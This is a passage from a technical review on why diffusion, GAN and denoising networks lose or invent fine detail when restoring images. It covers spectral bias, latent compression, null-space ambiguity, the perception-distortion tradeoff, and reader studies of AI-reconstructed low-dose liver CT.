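To test the finished images, Falck and colleagues summarized the high-frequency part of each image's spectrum in two numbers, as Dzanic and colleagues had done for earlier models. They then used a simple classifier to try to tell real from generated images by these numbers. On the top quarter of the frequency range, its accuracy was 65.4% for DDPM and 51.8% for EqualSNR, where 50% is chance. Across a large set, the fine detail in DDPM's images therefore differed measurably from that in real ones, although many individual images still passed as real.

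EqualSNR also did better than DDPM on artificial images with 46 to 50 white pixels scattered on a black background, a stand-in for medical and satellite images in which tiny features matter. It generated the right number of white pixels, while DDPM generated too many on average. A model with a frequency bias can therefore add false small structures as well as lose real ones.

EqualSNR lost most of its advantage on ordinary photographs. With 1,000 steps and the better of two noise schedules for each method, FID was 13.63 for EqualSNR and 13.85 for DDPM on CIFAR-10, and 19.80 and 20.09 on churches. On faces, EqualSNR was worse, at 8.56 against 6.59. Falck and colleagues describe the two as on par overall and note that FID may miss errors in fine detail. But EqualSNR needed fewer steps. With 50, its FID on churches was 19.42, against 29.36 for the best DDPM version.

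These experiments don't isolate the effect of the noise, because EqualSNR also divides each wave's training error by its variance, which makes weak waves count as much as strong ones. Another test suggests that weak signals are only part of the problem and that the network or its training loss also contributes. *Spectral Regularization for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a standard DDPM on 64-pixel checkerboards, whose power lies mainly at a few high frequencies. By the formula above, these strong waves should have survived the noise well, yet the model smoothed the pattern and spread its power over neighbouring frequencies. This failure resembles that of GANs on shifted faces. Adding a loss on the strength and position of the waves made the squares sharper.

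### Deficits and overshoot in recent models

Later measurements show that the problem extends beyond small test models. Zhang and colleagues compared the average spectra of real photographs with those of images from several diffusion models and found that the gap widened as frequency rose. The generated images usually had too little power at middle and high frequencies, though using more steps narrowed the gap.

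Part of the shortage of fine detail arises during sampling. In training, the network receives real images with noise added, but during generation it receives its own earlier output, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Yu and Zhan (2025), in *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, measured its effect by adding noise to real images, running the sampler from there, and comparing the result at each step with the same images noised directly. Low-frequency energy was too low throughout the run, while high-frequency energy was too low only near the end. Exposure bias therefore affects coarse structure too, but the loss of fine detail occurs when the model has few steps left to correct it.

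The choice of sampler also changes the spectrum of the generated images. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (Davidson, Issachar and Benaim, 2026) found that deterministic sampling produced too much power at low frequencies and too little at high ones. Stochastic sampling, which adds fresh noise at every step, produced too little at all frequencies. The paper's method adds the same total amount of fresh noise but puts more of it into frequencies that have not yet formed. This reduced the spectral errors without retraining and lowered one model's FID from 8.26 to 6.27.

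In October 2026, Ahn, Wang and colleagues came closer to removing the shortage of high-frequency power in *Correction Training for Diffusion Models*. They trained a second network, the corrector, to predict the true image from the diffusion model's estimate of it, and applied the corrector several times at each generation step. Without correction, the generated images had too little power, particularly at high frequencies. With six corrections, their average spectrum roughly matched that of real images, and with more, it had too much power at both low and high frequencies. Each spectrum was averaged over only 100 images, so the trend matters more than the exact number of corrections.

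Making two corrections per step improved one model's FID from 9.58 to 2.07 with about the same total computation. But when Ahn and colleagues added noise to real images and used the model to recover them, three or more corrections made the average error larger than that of the uncorrected estimate. In extreme cases, the corrector turned pizza toppings into neat disks and arranged strawberry seeds in a regular grid. This may be acceptable for making attractive pictures, but in a scan the same behaviour could replace an irregular structure with a tidy one, and the power spectrum might look better as a result.

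Methods designed around human vision may also improve the finest detail less than coarser detail. *CSFlow* weights training toward the frequencies that people see best. This reduced the spectral error at every frequency, but most between 1/32 and 1/8 of a cycle per pixel and least at the lowest and highest frequencies.

Some studies find an excess of fine content instead. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites earlier work by Corvi and colleagues in which diffusion images often shifted toward high frequencies. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that the spectra of generated images fall normally at first but, unlike those of real images, turn upward at the highest frequencies. These findings are compatible with reports of too little fine content, since a spectrum can be too low over most of the upper range and still rise at its end. The upturn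 also appeared when an autoencoder compressed and restored an image, so diffusion isn't needed to produce it.

### Detail lost in compression

Many diffusion models, including the Sentinel-2 model of Donike and colleagues, work on a compressed version of the image to save computation. An encoder network turns the image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. The diffusion model generates a new latent, and a decoder network expands it into pixels. In an example from *oboro* (2025), a color image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four channels, meaning four numbers at each position. This reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a compression of 48 to 1. Newer encoders with 16 channels compress 12 to 1.

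Compression can remove detail before the diffusion model runs. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) encoded and decoded the same images with a 4-channel and a 16-channel autoencoder, and measured a PSNR of 26.6 dB with 4 channels and 31.1 dB with 16, which means the squared error was nearly three times as large with 4 channels.

Medical images show a similar loss of fine detail. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts how breast MRI scans would look after an injection of contrast agent. A standard autoencoder that shrinks each side of the image eightfold lost fine blood vessels and tissue texture, even after they fine-tuned it on medical images. Its SSIM was 0.79, against 0.92 for a fourfold autoencoder they trained from scratch. The eightfold autoencoder nevertheless scored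 better on a version of FID (78 against 121; lower is better), probably because that metric uses features from a network trained on natural images. The two autoencoders were also trained differently, so compression may not explain the whole gap in SSIM.

Heavier compression can still give a high overall score. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) compressed brain MRI volumes about 170-fold with an SSIM of 0.962. Every image the diffusion model generates passes through the same decoder, so the autoencoder's accuracy sets an upper limit on the accuracy of the whole system. But a score averaged over an entire brain can hide the loss of a tiny lesion. Encoding and decoding reference scans that contain such lesions, without running the diffusion model, would check for this more directly.

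In restoration, compression affects the measurement as well as the output. *SlimDiffSR* (2026), a super-resolution method for satellite images, identifies the four-channel latent as a bottleneck that removes edge detail from the coarse input, and routes information around it. *When Latents Forget Pixels* (2026) likewise feeds information from the uncompressed input to the diffusion model and the decoder. These connections can preserve only detail that the instrument recorded.

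Ning and colleagues point out that an encoder can also move information between frequencies, so a rapid variation in the latent may represent a broad shape in the image. The signal-to-noise formula still applies to the latent's frequency components, but it no longer directly shows which image details the noise hides first.

However, latent models sometimes do better than models that work on pixels. *EO-VAE* (2026) trained super-resolution models on pairs of Sentinel-2 and aerial images. Its latent models clearly outperformed a diffusion model that worked on pixels, and ran 18 times faster. The choice of autoencoder also matters. In the tests of *MedVAE* (2025), autoencoders trained on medical images consistently did better on medical images than large autoencoders trained on natural images.

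### Spectra of restored scans and satellite images

Most of the spectral measurements above come from models that generate pictures from noise alone or from noise and a label. In restoration, the measured data already supply part of the image, so the amount of fine detail missing from generated photographs doesn't show how much will be missing from a restored scan.

Fine detail also depends on whether the model returns a best estimate or a sample. For a wave with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, the best linear estimate keeps only about 9% of the wave's power, so fine detail fades. A diffusion model that samples can restore the full power, but the data hardly determine the positions of the crests, so repeated runs may place them differently.

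Few studies have measured the spectra of diffusion models on medical or satellite images. *RA-CMF* (2026) restored CT scans with a flow model, which is closely related to a diffusion model, and measured the noise power spectrum, which describes the texture of the noise. Restoration brought the spectrum closer to that of the target scans. But the measurement used regions with little structure, so it can't show whether small vessels survived.

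Non-generative models can also smooth images. In *One Step Is Optimal* (2026), a study of low-dose CT, a conventional denoising network trained on matched examples lowered the average frequency of the noise by 22%, which gave the scans a smoother texture.

*Exploring the design space of diffusion and flow models for data fusion* (2025) converted satellite night-light images from the VIIRS sensor into the style of the older DMSP sensor. The diffusion models followed the target spectrum closely, while one flow model left too much power at high frequencies. But DMSP images are blurrier than VIIRS images, so the models had to remove fine detail rather than add it, as they would in super-resolution.

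## Why a realistic detail can still be false

A model could match the power spectrum of real images exactly and still put the wrong structures in a scan. The spectrum doesn't include the positions of the waves that make up an image, and in many restoration problems the measurement doesn't fully determine them either. Several realistic images then fit the same data, and even a network with no frequency bias would have no basis for selecting the true one.

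### Two scenes with one measurement

In a simple example, a scene has four pixels in a row, and an instrument records only their average. The scene is always one of two equally likely stripe patterns, (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, 1). Both average 0.5, so the instrument records 0.5 every time. The patterns also have the same power spectrum, because one is the other shifted by a pixel.

A restoration model could return flat grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This loses the stripes, and each pixel is off by 0.5, so the squared error summed over the four pixels is always 1. The model could also pick one of the two patterns at random. Its output would then have exactly the right power spectrum, but half the time every pixel would be wrong and the squared error would be 4. The rest of the time the error would be 0, so the expected squared error is 2.

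The null space of this instrument contains every change whose four values add up to zero. One such change is (1, −1, 1, −1), the difference between the two patterns. Another is the coarser (1, 1, −1, −1). Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split any scene θ into two parts:

θ = H⁺Hθ + (I − H⁺H)θ

Here H is the forward model written as a matrix, H⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and I is the identity matrix. The pseudoinverse turns data into the smallest image that fits them. The first part is the measurement component and the second is the null component. For (1, 0, 1, 0), the measurement component is flat grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the null component is the stripes, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The data determine the grey but contain no information about the stripes. Real instruments also record some patterns so weakly that noise hides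 them, and Bhadra and colleagues include these in a "generalized" null space.

The feasible set is narrower, because it contains only realistic images. In the example it has two members. It excludes the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0), which also averages 0.5 but never occurs in this imaginary world. Knowledge of which images are realistic, called a prior, can resolve much of the ambiguity left by the measurement. If every scene were (1, 0, 1, 0), the same crude instrument would be enough for a perfect restoration. Noise enlarges the feasible set, because more scenes could have produced the recorded data.

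Both stripe patterns and flat grey pass a consistency check because they average the recorded 0.5, while an output of (1, 0, 1, 1) fails because it averages 0.75. A simple correction subtracts the excess 0.25 from every pixel and gives (0.75, −0.25, 0.75, 0.75), which passes the check but matches neither stripe pattern. This correction repairs the measurement component but leaves the null component as the model produced it.

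### Maps of null-space errors

Bhadra and colleagues used this split to draw two "hallucination maps". The measurement-space map compares the measurement component of a restored image with the pseudoinverse image, so it doesn't require the true scene. The null-space map compares the null component of the restored image with that of the true scene, so researchers can draw it only in tests where they know the true scene. If a model returns (0, 1, 0, 1) when the scene is (1, 0, 1, 0), the measurement-space map is zero everywhere and the null-space map is (−1, 1, −1, 1).

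These maps can miss lost detail. The null-space map is defined as zero wherever the restored image has no null component, because no prior has acted there. A flat grey image has no null component anywhere, so its map is blank even though the stripes are gone.

The researchers tried the maps on simulated MRI scans that kept a third of the data. They compared a U-Net trained on 2,500 images of adult brains with two methods that learn nothing from other images. One favours images with few changes in brightness, and the other fits an untrained network to the single scan. Training gave the U-Net an advantage on adult brains. Its median SSIM in the regions flagged by the maps was 0.84, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for the other methods, which smoothed away fine structures that the U-Net recovered. The advantage nearly disappeared on scans from a study of epilepsy surgery in children, made on different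 scanners, where the U-Net scored 0.75 and the other methods 0.73 and 0.76. In one of these scans, the U-Net also produced distinct false structures that the other two methods did not.

One false structure appeared in the output of all three methods but not in the null-space maps. It came from phase errors that the researchers had added to the data to imitate an imperfect forward model, so false details don't always come from the prior.

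The maps are also hard to use in practice. Kc and colleagues point out that computing them requires decomposing the system matrix, which can exceed a computer's memory, and that developers may not have access to the matrix at all. There is no general rule for which errors to flag. Bhadra and colleagues smoothed each map, kept the top 5% of values and discarded regions smaller than 100 pixels.

### The price of a realistic image

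Flat grey has the smaller expected error and the stripes look more real. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict is general. By distortion they mean the average difference between a restored image and its own true scene. Perceptual quality, in their sense, doesn't depend on the true scene. It measures how closely the outputs, as a group, follow the distribution of real images. They relate it to the success rate of the best possible observer who tries to tell real images from restored ones:

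p = ½ + ½ · d_TV

where d_TV, the total-variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. An observer could recognize flat grey every time, since it never occurs as a scene, so p = 1. With randomly chosen stripes, the observer could only guess, and p = ½.

Blau and Michaeli prove that reducing the permitted distortion never improves the best attainable perceptual quality and may worsen it. This holds for any measure of distortion, including SSIM, although the tradeoff tends to be milder for measures that capture the content of an image. A method that has not reached this limit can still improve in both respects.

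For squared error, the cost of perfect realism is at most a factor of two, or 3 dB of PSNR. A model incurs exactly that cost if it draws at random from the images that fit the data, in proportion to their probability, as an ideal diffusion model would. In the four-pixel example, the squared error rises from 1 to 2. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, later derived the exact curve between these extremes, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives as

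D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the smallest possible expected squared error. P is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the restored and real images, the smallest root-mean-square change that would turn one collection into the other. P* is the value of P for the estimate that achieves D*. In the example, D* and P* both equal 1, and the best compromises are blends of grey and stripes.

| Restored image | Distance from real images (P) | Expected squared error (D) |
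|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 1 | 1 |
| Random stripes at half contrast, such as (0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Random stripes at full contrast | 0 | 2 |

As the image becomes more realistic, the first half of the contrast adds 0.25 to the error and the second half adds 0.75.

The weight of the adversarial term in a restoration GAN controls a similar compromise. Blau and Michaeli trained a GAN to denoise handwritten digits, using a loss equal to the squared error plus λ times an adversarial term. As they raised λ, the outputs became sharper but less accurate.

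Returning the single most probable image isn't safe either. In the same digit test, about one in eleven images in the dataset was blank. As the noise increased, the most probable answer was more often a blank, because all blanks are alike while each handwritten digit is slightly different. A blank is realistic in this dataset, but it is wrong when the original image contained a digit.

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 methods for fourfold super-resolution of photographs. No method had both the lowest error and the best perceptual quality. The most realistic method had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate one. Its squared error was therefore nearly twice as large, close to the theoretical factor of two.

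In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) connect perceptual quality to hallucination. They measure a restoration's uncertainty by the entropy power of its error, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a bell curve. They prove that a model with perfect perceptual quality has at least twice the inherent uncertainty, which is the spread of possible true scenes once the measurement is known. Their standard for perceptual quality is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's, because the outputs have to follow the right distribution for each measurement separately.

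The doubling is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose its true value comes from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the instrument adds noise with the same variance. After the measurement, the true value still has a variance of ½ around the best estimate. A realistic answer is a second, independent draw around that estimate with the same variance, so the difference between the answer and the truth has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1. The four-pixel example is a loose analogy, because entropy power applies to continuous quantities.

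Cohen and colleagues equate higher uncertainty with more hallucination, but entropy power doesn't measure how many structures are false or whether they matter. The result is also relative, so where the data leave little uncertainty, twice that amount is still small. Their experiments on super-resolution and filling in missing regions followed the predicted pattern, but used general image collections rather than medical or satellite images. The experiments also used an upper bound for the uncertainty, because the entropy of a whole image is very hard to estimate.

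### Detail transfer

Those results concern averages over many images, but Iagaru and colleagues ask when a model must get an individual image wrong. In the error they call "detail transfer", the model receives a measurement of a scene x and returns x + x_det, where x_det is a detail that doesn't belong there. In the example, x is (1, 0, 1, 0) and x_det is (−1, 1, −1, 1), so the model returns (0, 1, 0, 1). A detail can add, remove or replace something, so the definition covers both invented and lost detail.

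More exactly, x + x_det must be a realistic image. For every noise value in some chosen set, the model's output must lie within a distance η of x + x_det and at least η from x, and for at least one of these values the output must equal x + x_det. The distance η is the size of the hallucination.

A consistent model can transfer only details that are nearly invisible to the instrument. If the noise is smaller than ε, the noiseless measurements of the true scene and of the restored image both lie within ε of the recorded data. They can therefore differ by no more than 2ε:

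‖f(x + x_det) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε

Iagaru and colleagues then show that a consistent model with realistic outputs transfers a detail to x if and only if it is too accurate on the image that really has the detail. "Too accurate" means that the model's error on that image is at most η for all the corresponding noise values and zero for at least one of them, where η is at most half the size of the detail. In the example, a model that always turns 0.5 into (0, 1, 0, 1) restores one scene perfectly and therefore gets the other wrong. Researchers can test this condition without knowing the true scene, because it refers only to the image with the detail.

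The worst-case error depends on the diameter of the feasible set, which is the largest distance between any two of its images. Whatever the model returns is at least half the diameter away from one of the two most distant images, and either image could be the true one. The two stripe patterns are 2 apart (distance is the square root of the squared error), so the worst-case error is at least 1, and flat grey achieves this minimum.

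A consistent model with realistic outputs also can't make an error larger than the worst-case kernel size, which is the largest diameter over all possible measurements. This limit is 2 in the example, and a model that returns the wrong stripes reaches it.

Small transferred details are hard to avoid. Suppose a model is consistent, always returns realistic images and gives nearly the same answer on every run. Iagaru and colleagues prove that it will transfer some detail of any size below half the diameter of the feasible set. The same is true of a model whose outputs are realistic and barely change with noise, so training with added noise doesn't by itself prevent these transfers. The theorem doesn't cover a diffusion model that returns both stripe patterns over repeated runs, because its outputs vary, but a user who looks at only one run won't see that variation. A better measurement can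 shrink the feasible set, which a better network can't do. In the example, measuring the first pixel on its own would show which stripe pattern is correct.

### Handwritten digits at three noise levels

The paper also turns the theory into two checking procedures and tries them on MRI and satellite images. Its simplest experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Iagaru and colleagues blurred each 28 × 28 image and reduced it to 12 × 12 pixels. They trained the same super-resolution network three times, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training images. They inspected the first 100 test results by eye.

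The network trained without noise restored these images almost perfectly, including the digits it had never seen. At a noise level of 0.3, some results contained hallucinations. At 0.6, hallucinations were more frequent and more severe, and in one example a 4 came out as a 9.

Reducing the images from 784 pixels to 144 leaves a null space of at least 640 dimensions, yet the noiseless network produced no false details. No two digits in the collection have exactly the same coarse version, so each feasible set has only one member and the worst-case kernel size is zero. But the closest coarse images are only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of 0.3 is enough to make some of them indistinguishable.

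A false digit can also be very stable. The researchers took false results from the 0.6 network, reduced each one to a coarse image and restored it 50 times, adding a different sample of noise each time. The false digit came back every time. A radiologist or analyst who repeated a restoration with slightly different noise could easily mistake this stability for evidence that the detail is real.

The experiment agrees with the theory but doesn't prove that ambiguity caused every error. Noise also makes the task harder to learn, and the missing digits may have contributed to the errors at higher noise levels. The network is also not a generative model. The kernel size of zero depends on the collection being finite, because among all the digits people might write, two could well share a coarse version.

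### Accuracy at the cost of stability

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) had earlier shown in *The troublesome kernel* that making a model more accurate can make it less stable. Suppose a slightly uneven instrument gives the first and third pixels a weight of 0.2505 each and the other two 0.2495 each. The two stripe patterns now measure 0.501 and 0.499, so a model can learn to restore both perfectly. But a change of 0.002 in the data then moves the output by a distance of 2, which is 1,000 times as large, and noise of just over 0.001 can make the model restore the wrong pattern.

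A stable model would treat 0.501 and 0.499 as practically the same, so it would be inaccurate on at least one of the scenes. Whether a model should use the difference depends on the noise. With noise of 0.00001, the difference is real information, but with noise of 0.01, a model that relies on it is mostly responding to chance.

Gottschling and colleagues prove that such instabilities are not rare. They also show that a model that is too accurate on an image with a nearly invisible detail will put that detail into other images, which is called detail transfer. Iagaru and colleagues extend this result from linear to non-linear forward models and show the converse, that detail transfer occurs only when a model is too accurate in this way.

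### Limits of the worst-case theory

All these bounds depend on the set of realistic images, which nobody knows completely. Researchers approximate it with a finite collection, so the diameter they compute may be too small but not too large. A large computed diameter is therefore good evidence of ambiguity, provided the forward model is right, but a small one doesn't show that a detail is safe. If the four-pixel world also contains a rare bright spot, (2, 0, 0, 0), which averages 0.5 too, the true diameter is about 2.45 rather than 2. If the collection has no example of the spot, neither the computed bound nor a model trained on the collection will reflect it. Rare diseases and unusual buildings cause the same problem.

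The ceiling also assumes that every output is realistic. Iagaru and colleagues note that no general method can be guaranteed to detect unrealistic outputs.

Worst-case bounds ignore probability. If 99 of every 100 scenes were (1, 0, 1, 0), the feasible set would still have a diameter of 2, but a model that always returned that pattern would be right 99% of the time, with an expected squared error of only 0.04. A good prior reduces average error in this way, as it did for the U-Net of Bhadra and colleagues on adult brains. A low average error is less reassuring if the remaining scene contains a tumour, because the model would always miss it.

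The diameter also depends on how one measures distance. Iagaru and colleagues measure it within a chosen region so that the rest of the image doesn't obscure a small detail. But the result is still a single number with no information about spatial frequency. Like the fine stripes, the coarse patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both average 0.5 and are 2 apart.

### Ambiguity and frequency bias together

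Frequency bias comes from the model and its training, while ambiguity comes from the measurement and the range of realistic scenes. A model with a strong frequency bias might blur the stripes even if it received all four pixel values. An unbiased model that received only their average would draw perfect stripes but be wrong half the time. Larger filters, different upsampling or a spectral loss may help with frequency bias. Resolving the ambiguity requires more data about the scene, or reliable knowledge that rules out some of the candidates.

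In super-resolution and denoising, both problems mainly affect the same fine waves. They overlap less in gap filling, because a cloud over part of a satellite image hides both coarse and fine structure, and skipped lines in an MRI scan can allow errors at several scales.

Correcting the frequency bias can make the effect of ambiguity more visible. In the example, a spectral loss that pushes a model from flat grey to full stripes repairs the power spectrum but doubles the expected squared error. The model no longer loses the stripes, but the ones it produces are false half the time. This correction is worthwhile only if the data contain enough information to place the restored detail correctly.

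In their tests of fourfold CT super-resolution and threefold MRI undersampling, Kc and colleagues expected false structures mainly in the middle of the frequency range rather than at the very top. The measurement covers the low frequencies, up to about a quarter of the Nyquist frequency for the CT images and a third for the MRI scans. At the highest frequencies, even two repeated scans of the same object differ because of noise. When the researchers separated one CT patch into frequency bands, a false indentation appeared in the middle band. With heavier undersampling, they expect false structures in the low frequencies as well.

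## Removing noise without losing small or faint structures

In a noisy image, a faint structure and a random fluctuation can produce nearly the same pixel values, but a denoiser has to keep the structure and remove the fluctuation.

### How a denoiser separates structure from noise

A denoising network usually trains on pairs of images of the same scene, one noisy and one cleaner. The pairs don't label which spots are noise. The network learns which clean values usually accompany a given noisy pattern. If the training loss is squared error, the ideal output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability.

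Suppose one patch of liver in 100 contains a small lesion that lowers the patch's average brightness by 10 Hounsfield units (HU, the brightness scale of CT). Noise in this average has a standard deviation of 5 HU, and the scanner records a drop of exactly 10 HU. This reading is about 7.4 times as likely with a lesion as without one, but patches without a lesion are 99 times as common, so the probability of a lesion is only about 7%. A denoiser that minimizes expected squared error would therefore output a drop of 0.7 HU, which is too small to see.

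Halving the noise, which takes about four times the X-ray dose, raises the probability to 97% and the output to 9.7 HU. If one training patch in ten had contained a lesion, the ideal output at the original noise level would have been 4.5 HU. A denoiser can therefore erase a real lesion while working as intended, because such lesions were rare in training or the scan was too noisy.

A low-pass filter removes a larger share of a small structure's power than a large one's, because the small structure's power extends to higher spatial frequencies. For a round lesion of uniform brightness, 84% of the power lies below 1.22 cycles per lesion diameter. This limit is about 0.06 cycles per mm for a lesion 20 mm wide and 0.24 for one 5 mm wide. A filter that removes everything above 0.06 cycles per mm therefore keeps 84% of the large lesion's power but only about 20% of the small one's. The small lesion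 also has less power to begin with at the lowest frequencies, where power grows with the square of the area. At equal contrast, the large lesion has 256 times as much power there.

Noise occupies the same spatial frequencies as small structures. In a conventionally reconstructed CT scan, noise is weak at the lowest frequencies and rises toward the middle of the range, where a small lesion has much of its power, so no frequency cutoff can remove the noise and keep the lesion. A network can do better than a fixed filter by using shape and surroundings. For example, a vessel, unlike noise, continues into the next slice, but there are few such clues for a small round metastasis.

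### Pixel losses and adversarial losses

A denoising GAN usually combines a pixel loss with an adversarial loss, as the CT super-resolution model of Kc and colleagues does, and often adds a third term. With y the noisy image, x the clean one, G the denoiser and D the discriminator, a typical objective for the denoiser is

L_G = ‖x − G(y)‖² − λ₁ · log D(G(y)) + λ₂ · ‖φ(x) − φ(G(y))‖²

while the discriminator trains to minimize

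L_D = −log D(x) − log(1 − D(G(y)))

The third term of L_G, called a perceptual loss, compares features φ that another trained network extracts from the two images. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms, and many denoisers leave one out.

In the liver example, the pixel loss favours the drop of 0.7 HU. The adversarial loss penalizes that output if real scans contain either clear lesions or none. A denoiser that matched the real distribution would show a full 10 HU lesion in about 7% of such cases, whether or not the patient had one, and plain liver in the rest. Similarly, an adversarial loss may restore texture with the right strength and coarseness for a CT scan, but the position of each grain need not come from the patient.

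*Deep Learning for Brain MRI Artifact Correction* (Yu, Mdletshe and colleagues, 2026), a review of 30 studies that removed noise, motion blur and other artifacts, is broadly consistent with this account. It recorded over-smoothing in 12 studies and hallucination, meaning false or distorted anatomy, also in 12. It links over-smoothing to squared-error training and severely corrupted scans, and hallucination partly to GANs that alter anatomy the artifact had not affected. Networks trained with absolute pixel error, or with added perceptual or adversarial terms, tended to give clearer images. These links are tentative because a single author assigned some labels by looking at published images, and the studies differed in data and artifacts.

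Networks that processed both pixels and spatial frequencies had an average PSNR of 37.0 dB, compared with 32.1 dB for those that processed only pixels. Only four of the 30 studies used networks that included spatial frequencies, and they used different scans, so the network design may not explain the difference.

Yu and colleagues mostly reviewed tests on healthy people. They excluded work on patients with brain disease partly because an earlier motion-correction network had a normalized squared error of 0.043 on images of patients with brain disease and 0.012 on images of healthy people. High scores on healthy brains may therefore overstate accuracy in the patients who need a scan. Scores on simulated artifacts can also overstate accuracy. In all four studies that reported PSNR on both simulated and real artifacts, PSNR was 1.4 to 3.6 dB lower on the real ones.

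### Liver metastases at reduced dose

The best-known warning about denoised CT is a 2022 study by C. T. Jensen and colleagues, described by Delfino and colleagues. Three readers compared standard-dose scans, reconstructed by conventional filtered back projection, with reduced-dose scans reconstructed by AI. They rated the AI images higher for quality on average (3.6 out of 5 against 3.4), and the signal-to-noise ratio within the metastases was also higher (4.2 against 3.5). But the readers found only 136 of 161 lesions (84.5%) on the AI images, compared with 159 (98.8%) on the standard-dose images.

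Of the 23 lesions lost overall, 16 were no wider than 5 mm. Detection of the 65 lesions in this size range fell from 96.9% to 72.3%. The average dose also fell by about two thirds, from 34.9 to 12.2 mGy. Delfino and colleagues stress that the study can't show whether the dose or the algorithm caused the loss, because both changed together. It does show that a preferred image with a better signal-to-noise ratio can be worse for finding metastases.

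In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen (not the Jensen cited earlier) and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of dose and reconstruction method. The Norwegian team scanned 44 patients with known metastases three times during one injection of contrast agent, at average doses of 14.2, 7.8 and 5.1 mGy. They reconstructed every scan twice, once with a commercial AI product at its highest strength and once with iterative reconstruction, an established method that also reduces noise. Two radiologists, who did not know the dose or method, searched for 348 lesions up to 20 mm wide. The table gives the percentage of lesions that at least one radiologist found.

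| Lesion size | Standard dose, iterative | Standard dose, AI | Medium dose, iterative | Medium dose, AI | Low dose, iterative | Low dose, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.0 | 83.0 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 57.8 | 58.9 |
| Over 10 mm | 90.4 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| Over 5 to 10 mm | 84.0 | 84.0 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| Up to 5 mm | 67.2 | 65.6 | 50.0 | 45.3 | 32.8 | 25.0 |

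Lesion detection depended strongly on dose and hardly at all on the algorithm. The AI images had 40% less noise and a 67% higher contrast-to-noise ratio (the brightness difference between two tissues divided by the noise), but readers did not find significantly more lesions in them at any dose. False alarms were about equally common with both methods. At reduced dose, readers found slightly fewer of the smallest lesions in the AI images, but the differences were only three and five lesions out of 64 and could be chance.

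The lower dose is therefore the more likely cause of most of the loss in the 2022 study. The AI did not erase many lesions that the other method preserved, but it also failed to recover lesions hidden by the extra noise. Both methods suppress noise, so the experiment provides little evidence of how AI compares with no denoising. The reduced-dose scans were taken slightly later, when the liver had lost about 6 HU of contrast enhancement, which may have hidden some lesions. The product was trained on high- and low-dose scans, but neither study tested it as a GAN or diffusion model.

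Two other studies report a benefit. In *Low-dose liver CT* (Caruso, De Santis and colleagues, 2023), readers found 32 of 33 lesions up to 5 mm with AI and 26 with iterative reconstruction at a standard dose of 24.1 mGy. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, one of two readers found significantly more metastases with a high-strength AI setting, and in ten patients both readers found more. Both also judged the lesions' outlines clearer. Cao and colleagues, however, found no difference for 25 lesions up to 10 mm. AI denoising may therefore help some readers find faint lesions when the dose is adequate, but this evidence doesn't support using it to compensate for a large dose reduction when small metastases matter.

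### A benchmark for low-dose CT

Reader studies are too slow to repeat for every new network, so developers mostly rely on pixel scores. *Benchmarking deep learning‐based low‐dose CT image denoising algorithms* (Eulig, Ommer and Kachelrieß, 2024) compared eight denoisers on the same data after tuning each by the same procedure. The low-dose images simulated 10% of the normal dose for chest scans and 25% for abdomen and head scans. Each method was trained ten times from different random starts.

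The 15 test scans contained 11 annotated lesions. The researchers measured the pixel error against the high-dose image within a box around each lesion. RED-CNN, a plain convolutional network from 2017 trained on squared error, ranked first of the eight denoisers. WGAN-VGG, a GAN trained with an added perceptual loss, ranked last, though its error was still lower than that of the untreated low-dose image.

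| Image | Lesion error, chest (HU) | Lesion error, abdomen (HU) | Lesion error, head (HU) | Lung feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low dose | 169.2 | 23.7 | 8.4 | 0.70 |
| RED-CNN | 72.0 | 13.4 | 4.7 | 0.76 |
| WGAN-VGG | 94.8 | 16.4 | 6.9 | 0.98 |
| DU-GAN | 76.3 | 14.7 | 6.2 | 0.965 |

The methods rank very differently in the last column, which compares 91 measurements of brightness and texture across the whole lung with those from the high-dose scan. A perfect match is 1, and the two GANs scored much closer to 1 than the other methods. Eulig and colleagues suggest that at 10% of the dose, where the data leave much uncertain, GANs produce more realistic noise texture than networks trained on pixel error.

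Pixel error favors smooth images over realistic grain, an example of the perception-distortion tradeoff described by Blau and Michaeli. The high-dose reference contains noise of its own, so a GAN that produces equally strong grain in different positions adds error across the image that a smooth image avoids. A low pixel error in the box around a lesion shows that the lesion's average brightness and broad shape are about right, but not whether a radiologist would find it or whether the texture around it is real.

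Smoothing can also make an image score better than it should on other measures. For one liver metastasis, the contrast-to-noise ratio was 0.85 in the low-dose image and 3.13 after denoising with RED-CNN, which was higher than the 2.17 in the high-dose reference. The Norwegian reader study found the same kind of improvement without better detection. GANs also have faults that do not show up in texture measures. In muscle, the two GANs were the least accurate at recovering the average CT number, which an adversarial loss does not directly control.

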